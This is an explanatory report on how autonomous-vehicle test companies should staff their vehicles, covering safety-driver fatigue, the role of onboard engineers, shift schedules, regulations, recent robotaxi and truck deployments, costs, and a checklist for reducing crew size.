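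Waymo relies more on monitoring drivers for sleepiness than on tracking how long they have worked. Safety drivers rate their own sleepiness on a nine-point scale when they begin or resume supervising. Those who score 6 ("some signs of sleepiness") or higher should consider an extra break and then rate themselves again. A camera monitors the driver for closed eyes and nodding, and trained people elsewhere check the video. If the driver has had little to do for a while, the car can present a question about the road, which the driver answers with a button on the steering wheel. A driver who keeps missing these prompts may get a call from support staff or an instruction to pull over.

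Waymo also recommends giving tired drivers other work off the road, so that they aren't penalized for admitting fatigue. This makes sense, but Favaro and colleagues do not report how much any of the measures reduced missed hazards. A company without a fatigue-management system like Waymo's would be safer with a fixed limit on shift length, and even Waymo's system is better used to end a shift early than to justify continuing it.

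### Why the engineer may miss a tired driver

Waymo observed and interviewed its own test crews and found several problems with relying on the engineer to notice when the driver is getting sleepy. The engineer sits beside the driver, facing forward, and can't see the driver's face clearly. The engineer may also be busy with other work.

Crew members took pride in not looking tired in front of each other and were reluctant to report a colleague they liked. They tended to take extra breaks when their colleague needed one rather than when they needed one themselves. Some stopped judging their own tiredness and assumed all was well until their colleague spoke up, which Favaro and colleagues call a diffusion of responsibility. The second person also had trouble staying alert, especially when their only task was to watch the driver.

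This is some of the most direct evidence about real test crews, though Favaro and colleagues don't report how often each problem occurred. Waymo also runs some tests with only one person in the vehicle, so it has an interest in showing that a second person is not enough. Still, the problems are plausible, and a company can reduce them cheaply. Each person should rate their sleepiness privately, on their own work device while the vehicle is parked, and a supervisor outside the vehicle should decide when the crew must stop. The driver's camera should point at the driver's face, which the engineer can't watch.

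### When both people are tired

An engineer who has been on board as long as the driver may be just as tired. In the earlier invented example, adding an engineer raises the share of dangerous events caught from 80 to 88 percent. Suppose a tired person catches 30 percent fewer events of every kind, the decline Greenlee and colleagues found in the simulator.

| Driver | Engineer | Dangerous events caught |
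|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Fresh | 88% |
| Fresh | Tired | 86% |
| Fresh | None | 80% |
| Tired | Fresh | 74% |
| Tired | Tired | 68% |
| Tired | None | 56% |

A fresh driver working alone catches more than a tired driver with a fresh engineer. A company should therefore replace a tired driver first, and not use an engineer to justify keeping that driver in the seat.

A tired engineer still helps a fresh driver a little, as long as the driver keeps watching carefully. If the driver relies on the engineer, relaxes and catches only 70 percent, the pair catches 78 percent, slightly fewer than a careful driver would have caught alone. A full set of tags doesn't show that the engineer is still alert.

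The four plans below combine these results with the companies' rules. They are proposals, because no experiment has compared shift lengths or seat rotations in test crews.

### A 30-minute trip

One driver can stay in the seat for the whole trip. Changing seats would mean finding somewhere to park and handing over, for little gain. The engineer is there mainly to diagnose any takeover and check that the driver isn't using a phone.

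The engineer's fatigue should not matter if the engineer and the safety driver both arrive rested, but the trip may come at the end of a long day. Preparing a test truck can take several hours, and the engineer may have spent the afternoon at a desk. Both should rate their sleepiness before they set off, and somebody else should take the trip if either is tired.

Attention can slip even on a short trip. Google saw incautious behaviour in some sessions shorter than 15 minutes, so the company should review cabin video from short trips as well as long ones.

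### A two-hour trip

Uber's later rule and the consortium's baseline both allow at most two hours without a break. If both people are qualified to drive, they should swap after about an hour. The bus drivers managed two-hour turns, but they had many more takeovers to keep them awake than a crew testing a mature system would have.

If the engineer can't drive, the crew should stop after an hour so the driver can get out and walk around for a few minutes. On a busy route with frequent takeovers, they could reasonably wait two hours.

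The engineer is more useful in the second hour than in the first, because the driver is more likely to need a short conversation or a reminder to stop. But the engineer's attention may also be falling, particularly if the screen has shown nothing unusual for an hour. Swapping seats gives both people a different task, although nobody has tested how much that restores their attention. One of the bus drivers said that watching his colleague drive was useful.

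When swapping, the drivers should do the handover while the vehicle is parked. The outgoing driver should describe anything the system has done badly since the last stop, and the incoming driver should adjust the seat and mirrors and check the controls before engaging the system.

### A four-hour shift

One driver could cover four hours of driving under Uber's later limit, with a break after two hours, but there would be no allowance for a delay. Manual driving to and from the route also counts toward the four hours, because the limit covers all time spent operating the vehicle from the driver's seat.

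When two people are qualified to drive, they alternate every hour, and each drives for two hours in total. Both should take at least 15 minutes off after the second hour. The engineer should not finish tags during that break, because the consortium expects rules on hours and breaks to cover the second person too.

An engineer who can't drive spends all four hours at the laptop. The company should assume that the engineer watches less reliably in the second half of the shift, and check whether this is true. Reviewers can find the bad plans that appeared on the screen and compare the share the engineer called out in the first hour with the share in the fourth. If the share is much lower in the fourth hour, the company should bring in a replacement after two hours rather than ask the driver to catch what the engineer misses.

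### An eight- to ten-hour shift

Under a four-hour seat limit, one driver can't cover eight hours of driving, however alert they feel. Two qualified drivers can, because each of them drives for four hours. With breaks, a briefing and a debrief, it takes a ten-hour day:

| Time | Activity | Total time in the driver's seat |
|---|---|---|
| 7:00–7:30 | Briefing and vehicle checks | None |
| 7:30–9:30 | A drives for an hour, then B | 1 hour each |
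| 9:30–9:45 | Break | |
| 9:45–11:45 | A drives for an hour, then B | 2 hours each |
| 11:45–12:15 | Meal | |
| 12:15–14:15 | A drives for an hour, then B | 3 hours each |
| 14:15–14:30 | Break | |
| 14:30–16:30 | A drives for an hour, then B | 4 hours each |
| 16:30–17:00 | Debrief | |

The person who isn't driving works as the engineer. If the whole shift, including breaks and briefings, lasts eight hours, the crew can drop the last two-hour block and finish by 3 p.m. Each person then drives for three hours. The minibus drivers' day was longer than either version. Excluding breaks, the two drivers had 10.5 hours to share, or a little over five hours each, which would have exceeded Uber's limit.

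An engineer without driver training can't relieve the driver. Besides holding a car licence, a relief driver must know how the system fails and have practised taking over from it. For a heavy truck, they also need a commercial licence. If the only qualified driver reaches the limit or becomes too tired, the vehicle has to stay parked until another driver arrives. A company that pairs a driver with an untrained engineer must therefore schedule a second driver for the afternoon. It should replace the engineer at the same time, so that the fresh driver isn't backed up by someone who has been on board since morning.

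Two qualified drivers can keep to the four-hour seat limit by swapping roles, but each is still on watch for eight hours, because working as the engineer is not rest. By the last block, the company should assume that both are tired and that the engineer adds little to safety.

A third qualified person would help more than another break. If three people share the eight hours, with two on board and one resting at the base, each is on board for about 5 hours 20 minutes and drives for 2 hours 40 minutes of that. The vehicle has to return to the base for each change, which suits a city loop better than a long motorway route. If a company can't provide a third person, it should drop the last block or use it for manual driving, provided one of the two still has the hours and alertness to drive safely.

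### From one day to the next

A company that changes shift start times should move them later, not earlier, because people generally sleep better that way. Favaro and colleagues give the example of moving a shift four hours later over two days, two hours at a time. If the next shift has to start earlier, the crew need extra time off first.

Good schedules don't prevent drivers from growing complacent over several weeks. In the field trial *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, 29 ordinary drivers used a driver-assistance system for four weeks. Two of the three groups were more likely to be distracted or take both hands off the wheel in the second half of the trial than the first, and the third did so often throughout. The AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* also found that people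 paid less attention after six weeks of practice with partial automation, at least on simpler roads.

A company should compare each driver's cabin video and takeover times both within a shift and over several weeks. If a driver's attention is poor in the first half hour, the company should check for complacency before shortening the shift. Closed-track practice with unexpected faults would address complacency more directly than another break.

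## Deciding when a test needs two people

A second qualified person makes a long shift easier to cover but adds a wage for every hour on the road. A company whose vehicle rarely needs help will ask whether it still needs both people. Without an experiment comparing one-person and two-person test crews, the company has to rely on industry guidance, the law and its own measurements.

### What the guidance recommends

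The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's voluntary guidance recommends carrying at least two people only during early-stage testing. It defines "early stage" as the demonstration of a prototype in an operational environment, a definition taken from a US defence handbook. Read literally, that covers almost any prototype on a public road, however rarely the safety driver has to take over. The definition sets no mileage or takeover rate at which the early stage ends, so each company has to choose its own.

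SAE's road-testing standard, J3018, reportedly goes further. Gardner Web's *SAE Updates Standards for AV Test Drivers*, a trade article on the 2019 revision, reports that SAE recommended two people in test vehicles to manage the workload and keep each other attentive. The article does not limit this advice to early-stage testing.

That is a journalist's paraphrase, and SAE revised the standard again in December 2020. The public summary of the newer version, SAE International's *J3018 202012* (2020), does not mention crew size. It recommends pairing novice testers with experienced ones and says the revision incorporates the consortium's guidance. A company that wants to cite J3018 as requiring two people should buy the full text and check the wording.

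Pairing a new driver with an experienced tester is different from pairing a driver with an engineer, because an engineer who has never supervised the system from the driver's seat can't teach a new driver when to take over.

Safe Autonomy's blog post *SAE J3018 for operational safety* (2024) advises every company testing on public roads to follow the standard, but finds that it includes little on measuring whether a safety driver reduces risk. The post warns against assuming that training is enough. A company also should not assume that adding a second person makes the test safer.

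### What the law requires

The testing rules that the California DMV adopted in April 2026 require one test driver, in the driver's seat, unless the company has a permit for driverless testing. They set qualifications for test drivers, remote drivers and remote assistants, but not for onboard engineers. The basic fee covers up to 10 vehicles and 20 test drivers, which leaves room for shifts but doesn't require two people in each vehicle.

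Two other rules affect the choice of crew. Companies must match a driver's training and experience to the maturity of the system, and they must submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. A company that tests with one person could use the safety case to explain how it knows the driver stays attentive.

The same rules opened California's roads to self-driving trucks weighing more than 10,000 pounds. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that the state issued its first truck-testing permits in August 2026, to Aurora and Kodiak. Both companies must keep a safety driver behind the wheel. The current requirements may not last, because the Teamsters union has asked a court to repeal the rules, arguing that the state did not properly study their economic effects or weigh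 the risk to other road users.

The United Kingdom and China also focus their rules on the person who can take control. The British government's code of practice for trials calls for a driver or operator, inside or outside the vehicle, who is ready and able to take over. China's national road-testing rules of 2021 require a test driver who monitors the vehicle and its surroundings and can take over at any time. Chinese cities and provinces add their own rules, so a company should check the terms of each permit before choosing a crew.

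### Who was on board in 2025 and 2026

Tesla moved its safety monitors several times after launching a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. For the first two months, according to Electrek, an employee sat in the front passenger seat with a button that stopped the car. When the service expanded to motorways that September, Tesla moved the employee to the driver's seat.

A stop button helps if the car is about to hit something, but not if the car is already blocking traffic. Electrek's *awkward tesla robotaxi incident proves optics over safety* (2025) describes a monitor who had to get out in the middle of traffic and walk round to the driver's seat after the car got stuck during a left turn. Futurism's *tesla robotaxi safety driver forced to drive* reports that another monitor had to change seats during the first week of the service, after a car struggled to leave a car park.

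In January 2026 Tesla took the safety monitors out of some cars, but other cars carrying monitors followed them, according to Hurd's *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’ Are Accompanied by Cars* (2026). By August the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors on board, based on evidence from the founder of an independent website that tracks the cars (IT之家, *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行*, 2026).

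Waymo followed a simpler plan in the same city, testing for six months with a safety driver and six months without one before it opened its commercial service, according to Electrek. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Nuro and Uber plan to carry employees in their driverless Lucid cars before opening to the public in early 2027, GeekRadar reports.

A trucking company may use different crews in different places. Aurora's second-generation trucks run with nobody behind the wheel, and its network has ten driverless routes across the southern United States (Lockridge, 2026, *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*). But the company still needs a safety driver in California.

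Aurora's earlier trucks had carried a safety observer, as 中财网's *Aurora二代无人驾驶硬件移除安全员加速规模商用* (2026) reports, and the manufacturers PACCAR and Volvo had yet to approve running without one. It isn't clear from the word "observer" whether that person could brake or steer, so comparing crews requires knowing which controls each person could reach.

| Position | Example | What the person can do | Main limit |
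|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's seat | Aurora and Kodiak in California | Steer, brake and accelerate | Can't safely study the software while watching the road |
| Passenger seat, beside a safety driver | Torc's safety conductor | Read the software, warn the driver, pause the test | Depends on the driver to act |
| Passenger seat, alone | Tesla in Austin, summer 2025 | Stop the car | Can't steer round a hazard or drive a stuck car away |
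| Following car | Tesla in Austin, January 2026 | See the car's movements and reach it if it gets stuck | Can't steer it, and may not see what is ahead of it |

These examples show which risks companies and regulators accepted, but they don't show that a smaller crew was as safe, because each company was also improving its software.

### What a diagnosis costs

Suppose an onboard engineer costs $60 an hour, including overheads. The company then pays $120 for each takeover the engineer sees if the driver takes over once every two hours, and $12,000 if it happens once every 200 hours.

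The engineer's account will not always change the diagnosis, so the last column assumes that the account corrects the log reviewer's conclusion in one takeover out of ten.

| Hours between takeovers | Takeovers in 2,000 hours | Cost per takeover | Cost per corrected diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | $120 | $1,200 |
| 20 | 100 | $1,200 | $12,000 |
| 200 | 10 | $12,000 | $120,000 |

In every row, the company spends $120,000 on the engineer over the 2,000 hours. That buys a thousand first-hand accounts early in development but only ten later, and the log and the driver's explanation would cover much of what those ten contain.

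A rare takeover may still be worth more than a common one, because it can reveal a fault that developers have never seen. But the company can investigate it more cheaply without an engineer on board. The driver can record a short voice note once the road is calm, then spend half an hour with a reviewer. That interview costs about $60 at the same hourly rate for each person. The company loses the engineer's note of what was on the screen, but it can record the display automatically. Automatic sorting can also help reviewers decide which takeovers to examine first.

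At $12,000 per takeover, diagnosis alone rarely justifies paying for a second person. The company then has to decide whether that person is worth the cost as a safety measure.

### Rarer failures and a less attentive driver

Because a better system is harder to supervise, a nearly finished one might seem to need a second person more than an early one does. Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues (2023), in *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation*, point out that the risk depends on two rates multiplied together:

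missed failures per hour = failures per hour × share of failures the driver misses

Suppose an early system fails every 2 hours and the driver misses 20 percent of the failures, or one every 10 hours. If a later version fails every 200 hours and a complacent driver misses 60 percent, one failure is missed about every 333 hours. Measured by missed failures per hour, testing is about 33 times safer, even though the driver is three times as likely to miss any given failure.

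The public may not see that benefit if the company expands its testing. A fleet that grows from 10 vehicles to 333 would have as many missed failures in total as before. The remaining failures could also be more dangerous than the early ones, because developers tend to fix the common faults first.

The value of having a second person watch depends on the same two rates. In the earlier invented example, adding an engineer raised the share of dangerous events caught from 80 to 88 percent, or 8 more in every 100. If a dangerous event occurs every 2 hours, the company pays for 25 hours of the engineer's time, or $1,500, for each additional event caught. If one occurs every 200 hours, it pays $150,000.

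A complacent driver leaves more for the engineer to catch. If the engineer caught an extra 20 events in every 100, the cost per extra event caught would fall to $60,000. If one in 50 of those events would otherwise have killed or seriously injured somebody, the company would be paying $3 million to prevent each death or serious injury. Many people would consider that worth paying, but the company should first check whether something cheaper would prevent as many.

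### Cameras, prompts and remote observers

A camera facing the driver is the most obvious substitute for a second person. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends monitoring every safety driver. It advises real-time warnings where the system under test calls for them, and regular reviews of the recordings where there are no warnings. It also advises using mature monitoring technology and not testing a new camera system and a new driving system together. The consortium expects monitoring to become more important as failures get rarer, which is also when it stops advising companies to carry two people.

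Most driver-monitoring cameras check whether the driver is facing the road. Gerling Konrad and colleagues tried to measure whether the driver had looked at the traffic. Seven people acted as safety drivers on 25 laps of a route in Sydney while an infrared camera tracked their head direction. Software compared this with the positions of pedestrians and vehicles the car had detected near a busy junction. It classified attention as regular in 15 cases and low in 10. Attention fell as people got used to the technology.

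This is a promising way to spot complacency, but the study does not show that the 10 low-attention cases were dangerous. The software sorted the laps into two groups by comparing them with one another, so it would have labelled some "low" even if everyone had been careful. It did not track eye movements or detect fatigue. It also did not cover anything more than 15 metres ahead, a distance a car travels in three quarters of a second at 45 mph. If the car fails to detect a pedestrian, the software can't check whether the driver looked at them.

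When a driver has had little to do, Waymo's system presents questions, called in-car tasks. These improve alertness only briefly, as Favaro and colleagues acknowledge, so the system repeats them, and can do so more often if the driver has recently missed some. Drivers may ignore any question if they need to concentrate on the road. A correct answer shows that the driver is awake, but not that they would notice a cyclist.

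Waymo's "secondary alert" is for drivers who switch off the automation without noticing, for example by bumping the accelerator after hitting a pothole. Nobody is then driving the car. The car gives one alert when the automation switches off and a second if the driver still seems unaware, though it can skip the second in an emergency, when it might distract the driver. If the driver doesn't respond, the system can notify support staff. An engineer watching the screen could give the same warning, so software can largely take over this part of the engineer's job.

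In Waymo's framework, when the camera flags a driver as possibly tired, several remote observers independently rate the video. They also check other drivers periodically, and they can't tell which videos were flagged, so the flag doesn't influence their ratings.

At $60 an hour, an observer who covers ten drivers costs $6 per vehicle-hour. But an observer who watches each driver for one minute in every ten would see part of a 26.5-second glance, the length of the longest one in Tempe, only about one time in seven. The company therefore needs an automatic camera that watches continuously. Remote observers also depend on a data connection, so the camera must be able to warn the driver without one.

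Periodic ride-alongs cost the same $6 if an engineer joins for one hour in ten. They let the company check how the driver handles takeovers and whether the display is still useful. They are a poor way to collect rare takeovers, because the engineer misses nine out of ten and each one the engineer sees still costs $12,000. Drivers may also behave better when an engineer is in the car. Ride-alongs are more useful when the company uses them mainly for new software, unfamiliar roads and drivers whose camera records have got worse.

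Together, these measures can replace much of the engineer's work, including reminding the driver to pay attention. But none of them reliably gives the driver independent warnings about the road, such as "Cyclist right".

### The case for two people and the case for one

When a company keeps two people in the vehicle, one can object if the driver uses a phone, or warn of a bad plan, even if the camera fails or the connection drops. The company also avoids relying on a change whose safety it can't easily evaluate, since a smaller crew may go months without a crash even if it is more dangerous. Uber's operators drove alone for about five months before the fatal crash in Tempe.

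A company that uses one person can defend that choice by citing the loafing found in laboratory studies and Favaro and colleagues' conclusion that a second person is not a sufficient guard against fatigue. Adding a second person also exposes one more person to injury from hard braking or a crash.

The company could spend the engineer's wage on a relief driver instead. In the earlier invented figures, a fresh driver alone caught more dangerous events than a tired driver with a fresh engineer. This is a reason to remove the engineer only if the company hires the relief driver, because if it keeps the money, it has removed a protection without replacing it.

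Waymo's framework is a reasonable compromise. New safety drivers start with a colleague and work alone only after an assessment, and only with certain software releases. Drivers with frequent or severe fatigue need another assessment before working alone. Crew size therefore depends on the driver and the software, so the same vehicle might carry two people in the morning and one in the afternoon.

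On this evidence, a company should start with two people. It should remove the second person only when there is little left to diagnose and the company has shown that the driver stays attentive alone. A low takeover rate means there is little to diagnose, but it also makes it harder for a lone driver to stay attentive.

### A checklist for changing the crew

The recommendations below are proposals based on the evidence above, and a company should adjust the numbers to its own roads and vehicles.

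| Situation | Crew |
|---|---|
| New system, new type of vehicle or new city | Safety driver and engineer |
| Newly qualified safety driver | Safety driver and an experienced safety driver |
| Major software update | Safety driver and engineer for at least the first 50 hours |
| A takeover at least every 20 hours, with causes still unclear | Safety driver and engineer |
| Rare takeovers, but no camera alerts or regular video review | Safety driver and a second person who mainly watches the road |
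| Rare takeovers, familiar roads, working camera alerts, remote support and a relief driver | One safety driver, with occasional ride-alongs |

In the fifth situation, a company can easily make the mistake of keeping an engineer on board for safety but leaving them to watch a screen. When there is little to diagnose, the engineer should put the laptop away for most of the trip and look outside, so that two people are watching the road.

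Before removing the second person, the company should:

- Name someone who can stop the change and who does not answer for the testing budget or mileage targets.
- Install the camera alerts and remote support first, and check that they work while two people are still on board.
- Count how often the engineer noticed a dangerous event before the driver did. If this still happens regularly, the engineer should stay.
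- Compare the two arrangements with the same drivers, routes, software and shift lengths, alternating between them from day to day.
- Review randomly chosen video at the same rate for both, and not just video of reported violations.

The company should take the same measurements before and after the change:

| Measure | Where it comes from | Reason to bring back the second person |
|---|---|---|
| Glances away from the road longer than two seconds | Camera, per hour of automated driving | Clearly more when the driver is alone |
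| Phone use | Camera and random video review | Any confirmed case |
| Faults caught without an alert | Closed-track tests after a long quiet stretch | Fewer caught, or slower takeovers |
| Sleepiness | Private ratings at each stop | More ratings of 6 or higher on the nine-point scale |
| Takeovers with a usable explanation | Voice notes and debriefs | Reviewers can no longer tell why the driver acted |

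Counting long glances away from the road can show fairly quickly whether drivers are less attentive alone. If drivers look away for more than two seconds once an hour with a colleague and twice an hour alone, 50 hours of each would produce about 50 long glances with a colleague and 100 alone. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, provided it doesn't come from just one or two drivers.

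Missed failures take much longer to measure. If a driver works alone for 300 hours without missing a failure, the true rate could still be as high as one miss every 100 hours, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A first month without a miss is therefore weak evidence that one person is enough, and the company should keep measuring after the change.

The second person should also return whenever the conditions behind the decision change, such as after a major update, on unfamiliar roads or when the camera system is not working. A returning engineer needs the full pre-trip briefing. Safety drivers should be able to ask for a colleague at any time without losing pay or shifts, because they may notice a problem before it appears in the measurements.
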